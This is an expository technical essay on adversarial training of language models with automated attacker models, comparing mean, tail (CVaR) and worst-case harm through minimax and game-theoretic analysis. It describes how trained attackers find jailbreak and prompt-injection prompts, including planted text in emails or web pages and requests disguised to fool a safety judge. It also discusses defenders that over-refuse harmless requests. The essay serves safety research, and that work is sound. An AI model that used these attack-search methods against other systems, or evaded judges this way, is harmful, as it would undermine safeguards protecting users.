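# Training language models on machine-generated attack prompts as worst-case optimization

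## Average, tail and worst-case harm over prompts

Adversarial training of a language model means searching for prompts on which the model behaves harmfully and then training it to behave well on them. People once did most of the searching by hand, but developers can now automate it by training a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts that draw harmful responses from the first, the defender. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, credit the idea to Perez and colleagues (2022). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now use some form of adversarial training on almost all leading models, but progress on worst-case robustness is slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists training against diverse attacks as "a standard but flawed defense". Training on many alarming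 prompts does not necessarily minimize the worst harm that a prompt can cause, though researchers often justify the method by its effect on the worst case.

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response that the developers want, and training raises the probability of that response. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Models trained this way can start producing odd text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from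 another, and grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model.

### The attack-and-train loop

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out the loop in a plain form:

1. The attacker produces a prompt.
2. The defender produces a response to it.
3. A judge, in their experiments a separate safety classifier, estimates the probability that the response is harmful. That estimate is the attacker's reward.
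4. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker toward prompts with high reward, less a KL penalty that keeps its prompts readable. Any prompt that scores above a threshold goes into a dataset.
5. The researchers instruct the defender to write a refusal to each stored prompt, then fine-tune it to give that refusal without the instruction.

The last step can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a reference answer. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reward the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Bullwinkel and colleagues reward it for harmless responses to attacks and for helpful responses to ordinary requests. Without the reward for helpfulness, a defender could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything.

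What counts as a harmful response depends on the kind of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its policy forbids, for instance by wrapping a dangerous request in role-play. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to direct it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling jailbreaks "prompt injection". Wallace and colleagues divide injection into direct and indirect kinds. In direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attack sits in third-party material that the model reads while working. The attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's public account of the same project, might control part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. The requested action may be ordinary, such as uploading a file, but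 it is harmful because the model does it on a stranger's orders. Refusing the user's whole task doesn't count as success either. For injection, the "prompt" below means everything the defender reads, including the planted text.

### Three ways to add up harm

Let L(x) be the probability that the judge labels the defender's response to prompt x harmful. It is a probability because the defender samples its responses, so it can refuse the same prompt nine times and comply on the tenth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it elicitation probability.

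A single response to each prompt is a poor guide to L(x). Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests with no jailbreak added. When they took one response per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it produced at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. For Llama, most of the requests therefore had a small L(x) that a single response would almost never reveal.

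Papers usually publish the attack success rate, which is a different quantity. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, so their rate rises with the number of attempts. If L(x) = 0.05, an attacker with twenty independent tries succeeds at least once about 64% of the time.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how L(x) aggregates over prompts. A defender receives prompts from five families, A to E, and every prompt within a family has the same L(x).

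| Family | Share of prompts | L(x) | Share of all harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.01 | 9.4% |
| B | 25% | 0.05 | 19.5% |
| C | 10% | 0.20 | 31.3% |
| D | 4.9% | 0.50 | 38.3% |
| E | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.5% |

Mean harm is the average of L(x) weighted by each family's share, which is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.049 × 0.50 + 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.064. A prompt drawn at these shares therefore leads to a harmful response about 6.4% of the time.

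Tail harm is the average harm over the worst fraction of prompts, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the fraction is 5%, the tail consists of exactly families D and E, and the average is 0.509. Nearly all of that comes from D, because D makes up 98% of the tail. If the fraction is 0.1%, the tail contains only E, and tail harm is 0.95.

Maximum harm, or worst-case risk, is the largest L(x) over all the prompts that an attacker may submit, here 0.95. It does not depend on the prompts' shares, so it would be the same if E were a thousand times rarer, provided that somebody could still write such a prompt. *AutoRed* (2025) frames red-teaming this way, as finding the prompt that maximizes the expected harmfulness of the response.

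Mean harm puts only a loose limit on tail and worst-case harm. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this for safety losses during fine-tuning in *Beyond Average Safety*. Suppose the loss is just above the unacceptable level on a fraction α of examples and zero on the rest. If α times that level is below the permitted mean, the model meets the limit on the mean even though its loss on that fraction is unacceptable. Similarly, a limit of 0.064 on the mean of L(x) would allow a defender that is perfectly safe on 94% of prompts and certain to do harm on the other 6%.

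Real models show something similar. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harms such as bias and unfairness, compares models by their average risk and by their average risk over the worst 5% of cases. Models with similar average risk differed in the tail, where Llama-3 405B scored more than four times as high as the lowest-risk model. The scores measure cumulative log-risk, so this factor is not a ratio of probabilities.

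Tail risk can also refer to responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse training that improves the worst fraction of the model's possible responses to each prompt. L(x) is already an average over responses, so the tail in the five-family example is a tail of prompts.

Which of these a developer should care about depends on who writes the prompts. If a million prompts arrive in the proportions shown in the table, about 64,000 lead to harmful responses, and only 950 of those come from family E. A developer who regards all harmful responses as equally bad, and whose users do not look for weaknesses, therefore has good reason to work on C and D. That priority can change if some harmful responses are worse than others, a difference L(x) ignores. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) considers settings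 in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so a low failure rate offers little reassurance. The priority also changes if a person who wants harmful help knows about family E, because that person will send only prompts from that family and the relevant failure rate is then 0.95.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning works on the mean

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a loss averaged over the examples in a dataset. Each example has the same nominal weight, so a family of prompts influences the model's parameters in proportion to its number of examples. If the developers collect safety prompts at the shares in the table, a dataset of 1,000 will contain about 600 from A and, on average, one from E. There is a 37% chance that it contains none from E, in which case the training does not address that family directly.

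The usual loss gives bad prompts slightly more weight than mean harm does, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired response, which rises steeply as that probability nears zero. If any safe response counts as the desired one, family E accounts for 3.8% of the total loss in the example, compared with 1.5% of the mean harm. This extra weight disappears if the dataset contains no prompts from E.

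Adding a separate safety term to the loss does not change this by itself. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the common practice as minimizing a weighted sum of the task loss and an average safety loss. In that average, many easy safety examples can offset a few severe regressions. They replace the average with a limit on the fraction of safety examples whose loss rises more than a set amount above its value before fine-tuning. This is an explicit tail objective, because the developer specifies the tolerated fraction.

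### How attack data move the target

The attack-and-train loop usually has no such number on the defender's side. In the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the defender maximizes the sum of two averages, its expected reward over attack goals and its expected reward over benign requests. The fine-tuning step of Yun and colleagues likewise maximizes the likelihood of refusals over the prompts in the dataset. The attacker changes the distribution over which the average is taken. If P is the distribution of ordinary prompts and Q is the distribution of prompts in the attack dataset, training now lowers the mean of L(x) under Q instead of under P, so any emphasis on the worst case has to come from Q.

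Even a very crude attacker shifts the training data somewhat toward the tail. Suppose it samples prompts at their ordinary shares and the developers keep only those that drew a harmful response. The kept prompts then follow the last column of the table. Family D rises from 4.9% of the data to 38.3%, E rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, and the average L(x) of a training prompt rises from 0.064 to about 0.28. This shift comes entirely from the selection of data. A and B still make up 29% of the dataset, and E remains rare. A trained attacker will concentrate more than this, but whether it settles on D, E or some mixture depends on its reward, its penalty and what it happened to find early in training.

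The difference matters for the defender. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that training on a family reduces its L(x) to zero and leaves the other families unchanged.

| Defender | Mean | Worst 5% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.064 | 0.509 | 0.95 |
| After attacks from D only | 0.039 | 0.215 | 0.95 |
| After attacks from E only | 0.063 | 0.494 | 0.50 |

Training against an attacker that writes only D prompts greatly improves the mean and the tail but leaves the maximum unchanged. If the attacker writes only E prompts, the maximum falls by nearly half and the mean barely changes. In actual training, resistance learned on one family may spread to others, or the defender may start refusing harmless requests. Prompts within a real family also differ in how much risk they carry. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt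 at attack, and the rewording alone shifted L(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A defender that has learned to refuse one wording may therefore still comply with another.

Ziegler and colleagues write that attack data help in the worst case only if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs. Their own experiment at Redwood Research is an early example of partial coverage. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and over three rounds they added examples that had fooled it. These were written by people, with or without a software aid, or paraphrased by a language model. They kept the training set at 166,210 examples by replacing ordinary examples with attacks, which made up about 11% of the set by the end.

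On test data from the ordinary distribution, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after the attack rounds. Yet the time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the software aid, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The ordinary test did not detect this improvement. Contractors still found failures, and because this classifier gives a fixed verdict on each input, one remaining failure is enough to keep the maximum failure probability over inputs at 1. Doubling the search time is useful, but it is not the same as lowering the worst-case risk.

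## Attacker and defender as two players in a minimax game

A developer who wants to lower worst-case risk directly can write that aim as a minimax problem. Let θ stand for the defender's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let X be the constraint set, meaning all the prompts that an attacker may submit. The developer then looks for

min over θ of [ max over x in X of L(x; θ) ],

where L(x; θ) is the prompt-level harm L(x) of the defender with parameters θ. The inner maximum is the harm at the worst prompt for one particular defender. The outer minimum selects the defender for which that figure is lowest.

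In the five-family example, an attacker that solves the inner problem exactly writes a prompt from family E. Fixing E cuts the maximum from 0.95 to 0.50 but lowers the mean by only about 0.001. The attacker then writes a prompt from D. Fixing D as well cuts the maximum to 0.20 and lowers the mean by a further 0.025, about 26 times as much as fixing E did.

A trained attacker is a language model, so it defines a probability distribution over prompts instead of choosing a single one. This doesn't change the maximum, because the average of L(x) under a distribution can't exceed the largest L(x) and equals it only when all the probability is on the worst prompts. The minimax problem is therefore also a game between two models.

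The attacker and defender play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker's payoff is the average of L(x) over the prompts it writes, and the defender's payoff is minus that average. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a fixed opponent, so writing E prompts is the attacker's best response to the untrained defender. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender's equilibrium strategy also solves the minimax problem.

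### Training on the worst input

Much of the theory comes from image classification. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained classifiers to withstand small changes to an image's pixels. Its objective is the maximum loss over the allowed changes to each image, averaged over images. Language-model versions often have the same structure, with attack goals drawn from a dataset in place of images and rewordings in place of pixel changes. They take the worst case over wordings but the average over goals, so a goal that is rare in the dataset still has little weight in the objective.

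Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A maximum over inputs is harder to differentiate because the worst input can change as the parameters do. Danskin's theorem (1967) gives conditions under which its gradient is easy to find. Let φ(θ) be the maximum over x of a loss g(θ, x). If g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, the set of inputs is compact (any finite set is), and a single input x* attains the maximum, then the gradient of φ is the gradient of g at x*. With finitely many inputs, this holds because x* is still the worst input after a small enough change in θ, so φ equals the loss on x* nearby. A developer can therefore find the worst input, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on it. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, so the theorem also covers language models whose L(x; θ)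 is smooth in θ.

Mądry and colleagues also claimed that the gradient at any worst input gives a descent direction, a direction in which a small step lowers the maximum loss, even if several inputs tie for worst. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which the step raises the maximum at any learning rate. When inputs tie, the maximum changes at the rate of whichever tied input's loss increases fastest, so a step lowers the maximum only if it lowers the loss on all of them. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving along the gradient raises the maximum and inferred that moving against it lowers the maximum, which does not follow when inputs tie.

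Suppose a defender has two parameters, and two prompts tie for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). A step in the direction (−1, 0), against the first gradient, lowers the loss on the first prompt but raises it equally fast on the second. A step in the direction (−1, −2) lowers both. For losses that are convex in the parameters, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that the subgradients of the worst-case loss, which replace the gradient at a tie, are the weighted averages of the tied gradients. In this example, weights of 60% and 40% give (0.2, 0.4), which points opposite to (−1, −2), the step that lowers both losses.

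Minimax training tends to produce such ties. In the five-family example, training on E lowers its L(x) until it reaches 0.50 and ties with D. From then on, more training on E alone can't reduce the maximum, and it will raise the maximum if it makes the defender even slightly worse on D. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for a better descent direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it for text models, where a finite set of attacks on each example stands in for all possible attacks. Ties are one reason to train on a mixed batch of attacks instead of only the worst one found. The method's practical benefit is less clear. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it made classifiers robust faster early in training, but the ordinary method still did better with one common network design. Latorre and colleagues say current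 theory cannot explain why.

### Approximate attackers and large steps

An attacker rarely finds the exact worst input. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in that case, although classifiers trained this way seem to resist the kind of change they trained on. Mądry and colleagues suggest that a search that stops at a local maximum has found the true maximum of some smaller set of inputs, so the training step makes progress on the game restricted to that set. For example, training against an attacker that never discovers family E can lower the maximum only over the other four families.

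Training can also stall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that if the wrong input is chosen as the worst one, its gradient can be zero, and the update then does nothing even though the true maximum loss could still be reduced. Similarly, the defender learns nothing if every prompt from the attacker already draws the safest possible response.

Training against a weak attacker can leave a model defenseless against a stronger one. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 classifier against a one-step attack, it labelled 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under a stronger attack that took several steps. Training the same network against the stronger attack gave 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step version of it. They had some evidence that this attack came close to the maximum possible loss, because the final losses clustered tightly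 when they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. They conceded that isolated inputs with a much higher loss could still exist. This evidence does not transfer directly to prompts, because an image attacker can follow a gradient through continuous pixel values, whereas a model that writes prompts chooses among discrete words and often receives only the judge's score.

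Large training steps cause a separate problem, even with a perfect attacker. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which the maximum changes at the current parameters, so it guarantees improvement only for a sufficiently small step. In the attack-and-train loop, the defender usually takes many steps on a stored dataset before the attacker searches again. Suppose those steps reduce E from 0.95 to zero but also raise D from 0.50 to 0.97. The maximum has then risen, even though the defender fit the stored data. Searching again after every small step would catch this earlier but would take far more computation.

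### A theorem about safety on every prompt

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive a much stronger claim from the game. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The claim is a theorem about an idealized version of this method, in which the judge gives a harmful response a reward of −1 and a safe response a reward between 0 and 1. The defender tries to maximize the average reward and the attacker tries to minimize it. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never writes.

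The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The players have reached a Nash equilibrium.
2. The attacker could switch to any prompt at all.
3. The judge makes no mistakes, so it gives −1 to harmful responses and only to those.
4. The defender could switch to refusing everything, and a refusal never scores below 0.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some prompt x₀ draws a harmful response at the equilibrium. The attacker could write x₀ every time and hold the average reward to −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is a best response, so it must do at least as well, and the average reward at the equilibrium must also be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt. Since the defender would gain by switching, the pair is not an equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption, so no such x₀ exists.

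The proof assumes the defender gives a fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their responses. Suppose the defender responds harmfully to x₀ half the time and gives a perfect answer, worth 1, the other half. The average reward on x₀ is 0, so an attacker that already holds the reward to 0 elsewhere has no reason to switch to x₀. For a defender that samples, the argument therefore shows only that L(x) is at most 0.5 on every prompt. The full result still holds if every safe response scores exactly 0, because any chance of harm then makes the average reward negative and gives the attacker a reason to switch.

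### How far the premises hold

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Being near one would still be useful, because if neither player can gain more than ε by switching, and harmful responses score −1 and safe ones 0, the same argument limits L(x) to 2ε on every prompt. But ε has to cover every possible switch, including a switch to prompts that nobody has found. If the attacker's reward stops rising during training, the optimizer has failed to find a better attack, but one may exist. The models that Liu and colleagues trained were clearly not at the equilibrium that the theorem describes, since even the 14-billion-parameter model responded harmfully to 37% of one set of adversarial prompts.

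The attacker in the experiments also has less freedom than the attacker in the proof. It starts from a seed prompt drawn from a dataset, earns a reward for preserving the seed's harmful or harmless intent, and pays a KL penalty. An equilibrium against such an attacker is little evidence of how the defender handles prompts the attacker would never write. Training one model in both roles adds a further complication, because a Nash equilibrium is defined by changing one player while the other stays fixed, but an update to shared parameters changes both. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) keep the two models separate for a related reason. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

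If the judge errs, the theorem guarantees only that the judge approves the defender's responses. The defender could give dangerous help on a prompt where the judge overlooks it, and neither player would have an incentive to change. Liu and colleagues tested for overfitting to the judge by training with one safety classifier and evaluating with others. The gains persisted, which makes it less likely that the defender had merely learned one classifier's quirks. However, the classifiers could share mistakes, and a single shared mistake would be enough to invalidate a claim about every prompt.

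### Refusing everything

The proof relies on a defender that refuses every prompt, and this defender is itself a solution of the pure safety game. Its L(x) is zero for every prompt, so no other defender can have a lower maximum. Every attacker is a best response to it because every attack fails. If all safe responses earn the same reward, this useless model scores the same as one that refuses dangerous requests and helps with everything else.

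Models sometimes end up close to this solution. Liu and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B, but the model went from complying with 92.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous to complying with 0.4%. Mądry and colleagues had seen something similar in small image classifiers, which gave every image the same label when trained against a strong attack but were accurate after ordinary training.

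Self-RedTeam counters this by giving the attacker harmless seeds as well as harmful ones, and by rewarding the defender for refusing only when the prompt is harmful. The defender's reward is the sum of a harm term and a refusal term. Liu and colleagues leave the size of each term adjustable. With both set to 1, the totals are as follows.

| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's response | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
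|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Refusing everything is no longer optimal, because refusing a harmless prompt earns 0 and a safe answer earns 2. As a side effect, if an attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels the prompt harmless, a harmful answer earns the defender the same score as a refusal (last two rows). A larger harm term would make the harmful answer score lower.

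The game can remain zero-sum when helpfulness is rewarded. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker receives the negative of these totals, so it also wins when it provokes an unnecessary refusal. The game stops being zero-sum when extra terms are added, such as the attacker's reward for preserving the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues propose treating these terms as limits on which strategies each player may use. The payoff then stays zero-sum, and they conclude that the theorem applies without change.

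That conclusion goes too far. One of their limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender that their proof depends on. The proof would still work with another permitted defender that is safe on every prompt. Such a defender would have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones without any dangerous errors. Whether any trainable model can do this is a large part of what developers want to know.

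If no available defender is perfectly safe, substantial harm can remain at equilibrium. Suppose the defender in the five-family example can learn to resist D or E but not both. If it always resists the same one, the attacker writes the other, so repeated training could cycle between the two. A defender that randomizes can reach an equilibrium by resisting D about 34% of the time and E about 66%. Its L(x) is then 0.33 on both families, which is the best it can do in the worst case but still far from safe.

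### Different goals for attacker and defender

Paulus and colleagues deliberately avoid a zero-sum game. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a judge compares pairs of outcomes instead of scoring each one. The defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker's preferences were simply the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither complies nor deflects. They argue that this would make the attacker's task too easy and leave the defender weak against real attacks.

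Instead, they swap the two goals. The attacker tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones, so gibberish is no longer an easy way to win. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request loses to one that preserves it. In their tests, this approach lowered attack success while largely preserving the defender's usefulness. For harmful requests, the swapped goal is also closer to L(x) than the reversed one, because it rewards the attacker for dangerous help rather than for any bad output.

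An equilibrium tells us less when the attacker and defender have separate goals. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best response is the defender's worst case by the defender's own objective. With separate goals, it is the worst case by the attacker's objective, and a different prompt may be worst by the defender's. An equilibrium then shows only that neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone.

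Giving the attacker and defender separate goals can nevertheless be a better way to find the true worst case. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues this for image classifiers. Training uses a smooth loss in place of the error rate, and an attacker that maximizes this loss may miss real errors. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes. On one altered image, it gives the correct class about 0.1%, barely ahead of the others, so it is right but its loss is about 6.9. On another, it gives the correct class just under 50% and a wrong class just over 50%, so it is wrong but its loss is about 0.7. An attacker that maximizes the loss picks the first image and finds no error. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the defender still minimizes the usual loss.

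The same mismatch can arise when a defender is trained on stored refusals. Its loss is high whenever it gives the stored wording a low probability, even if it would refuse safely in other words. An attacker rewarded for that loss could therefore learn to generate prompts that the defender would already refuse safely. Rewarding the attacker with the judge's estimate of harm avoids this, but the two players then optimize different quantities.

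KL penalties also affect the game's equilibrium. Suppose a safe response earns 1 and a harmful one 0, and the defender pays a KL penalty with weight 0.1 for leaving its original behavior. The optimal defender then multiplies the original odds of harm by e^(−10), so a prompt that starts at L(x) = 0.95 ends at about 0.0009. With a weight of 0.5, it ends at 0.72. A defender can therefore be at the equilibrium of the penalized game and still respond harmfully most of the time on some prompts.

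Paulus and colleagues show that their penalized game has a unique equilibrium if each model can set its output probabilities separately for every input. In that idealized case, the defender's best response to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker writes it. As long as every prompt has some chance of appearing, minimizing the defender's average penalized loss also minimizes its worst case. But a real defender trains on a limited sample of prompts, and each update to its parameters changes its responses to many others. The attacker's choice of prompts therefore affects which failures the defender learns to avoid.

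## Which risk measure a given attacker optimizes

If an attacker could search the whole constraint set and always return the prompt with the highest L(x), the defender would train to minimize worst-case risk. Most automated attackers are weaker, starting from the prompts a language model already tends to write and shifting toward more harmful ones. The rule for this shift determines which average of L(x) the defender learns to lower, and for several common rules a short calculation gives that average exactly.

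Let P be the reference distribution of prompts that the attacker writes before any training, and let Q be its distribution after training. Suppose P has the shares given earlier in the five-family example, from 60% for A to 0.1% for E. In practice, P comes from a language model and a set of instructions, so its tail may differ from the tail of users' prompts.

### Training on the worst fraction

A developer could sample prompts from P, estimate L(x) for each, and train only on the worst fraction α. The defender then minimizes CVaR at level α. Computing CVaR seems to require ranking all the prompts, but Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that finds the threshold and the tail average together. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the formula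 behind it. With α as the tail fraction, it reads

CVaR_α = min over c of { c + (1/α) · E_P[max(L(x) − c, 0)] }.

The best c is the level of harm at which the tail begins. For α = 5% in the example, c = 0.50 gives 0.50 + 20 × 0.001 × 0.45 = 0.509, the tail harm found earlier. Only prompts with harm above c affect the gradient, so a developer can adjust c during training instead of sorting every prompt. If the cutoff falls within a family, CVaR counts only part of that family. At α = 10%, the tail contains D, E and half of C, and CVaR is 0.35.

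The same number has a second form, known as the dual:

CVaR_α = max over Q of E_Q[L(x)], subject to Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α for every x.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) states it for a dataset of n examples, where no example may receive a weight above 1/(αn). For prompts, this means the attacker may write anything P contains but may not make any prompt more than 1/α times as likely as it is under P. At α = 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. The attacker can therefore raise E from 0.1% to only 2%, however harmful E is, and it puts the remaining 98% on D, up from 4.9%.

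This makes CVaR a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the highest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions, called the uncertainty set. Here that set contains every Q within the limit.

Sarykalin and colleagues warn against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail, because past data often contain too few extreme cases. A sample of 1,000 prompts from P contains about 50 from the worst 5%, which may be enough to estimate CVaR at that level. At α = 0.1%, the estimate depends on a single prompt, which may not come from E.

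### Reward with a KL penalty

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no limit on individual prompts. It maximizes

E_Q[L(x)] − β · KL(Q‖P),

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the attacker's own prompts and β sets the strength of the penalty. Yun and colleagues use this objective as their starting point, as do Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*. Its solution is

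Q*(x) = P(x) · exp(L(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(L(x)/β)].

Writing the objective in terms of Q* gives β log Z − β · KL(Q‖Q*) for any Q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at Q = Q*.

The table shows what this attacker writes in the five-family example.

| β | A and B | C | D | E | Average L(x) of attacks | β log Z |
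|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85% | 10% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.064 | – |
| 1 | 80.9% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.081 | 0.072 |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 14.0% | 30.8% | 6.0% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 32.4% | 59.5% | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The attacker writes more attacks from family E than from family D once β falls below about 0.116. At β = 0.05 it writes almost nothing else, which is the correct solution to the problem the developers set. Hong and colleagues suggest that attackers lose variety because reward maximization keeps reinforcing the few attacks that already work. They found that a larger β restores variety but makes the attacks much less effective. The table shows the same trade-off, even though it assumes perfect optimization. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 spreads the attacks over all five families and cuts their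 average L(x) from 0.95 to 0.25.

Yun and colleagues argue that an attacker should sample from Q* instead of maximizing reward. That helps if training would otherwise miss parts of Q*, but a perfect sampler with β = 0.05 would still take over 99% of its prompts from E. Its wording would vary, because Q* keeps prompts with the same L(x) in the same proportions as P does, whatever the value of β. An attacker whose prompts nearly all come from E may therefore have reached its optimum, but only if those prompts vary.

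### What the defender minimizes

Suppose the defender now takes a training step to reduce L(x) on prompts drawn from Q*. By the chain rule, the gradient of β log Z with respect to the defender's parameters θ is

∇ β log E_P[exp(L/β)] = E_P[exp(L/β) ∇L] / Z = E_{Q*}[∇L].

The factor β in front of the logarithm cancels the 1/β inside the exponential, so the last expression is the ordinary average gradient over the attacker's prompts. A defender who trains on these prompts with equal weights therefore takes a step that lowers β log Z, even without computing it.

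Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, prove this identity for a loss over a fixed dataset, with t = 1/β. They also show that the objective approaches the mean as t goes to zero and the maximum as t goes to infinity. For large β, the objective is roughly the mean of L(x) plus 1/(2β) times its variance, so a strong penalty gives only slight extra weight to the tail. A weak penalty makes optimization harder, because they show that the bound on how quickly the gradient can change grows in proportion to t, so the defender needs smaller steps as β shrinks. But the tied prompts that complicate minimax training cause no trouble here, because Q* is unique and includes all of them.

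Between the two extremes, β log Z differs from CVaR in how it treats rare prompts. CVaR limits the largest ratio Q(x)/P(x), whereas the KL penalty is proportional to the average of its logarithm. At β = 0.2, the KL-penalized attacker makes E about 60 times as common as in P, three times the limit under CVaR at 5%, but still takes half its prompts from A and B.

Because L(x) lies between 0 and 1, the exponential weighting can raise one prompt's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is 148 at β = 0.2 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. A type of attack whose probability under P is far below e^(-1/β) will stay rare in Q* even if it always works. If E's share of P were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the attacker with β = 0.05 would write E prompts 14% of the time and D prompts 85% of the time, although worst-case risk would still be 0.95.

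A fixed β also becomes a stronger penalty as the defender improves. Suppose training cuts L(x) to a tenth of its former value in every family. An attacker with β = 0.05 then behaves as an attacker with β = 0.5 did before. It draws about three quarters of its prompts from A and B and only 0.6% from E, although E is still the most dangerous family. To keep the same emphasis on the tail, developers would have to lower β in proportion to L(x).

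### When the gradient identity fails

The identity holds when the attacker is optimal for the current defender, the prompts are fresh samples from that attacker, and L(x) is both the attacker's reward and the defender's loss. Real training meets these conditions only approximately.

If the attacker's distribution Q differs from Q*, its penalized reward is lower than β log Z by exactly β · KL(Q‖Q*). *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) also uses this relation to train a generative adversary. The penalized reward is then a lower bound on the risk, and the developers can't tell how loose it is without knowing Q*. With β = 0.05, an attacker that has never found E could reach at most 0.35, compared with a true value of 0.60.

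Stored prompts cause a different error because their proportions stay fixed while the defender changes. A dataset collected at β = 0.05 contains about 165 E prompts for every D prompt. Once training has lowered L(x) on E from 0.95 to about 0.69, an optimal attacker would write D as often as E. A defender that keeps training on the old data minimizes a plain average dominated by E, so it gets little training signal to fix D.

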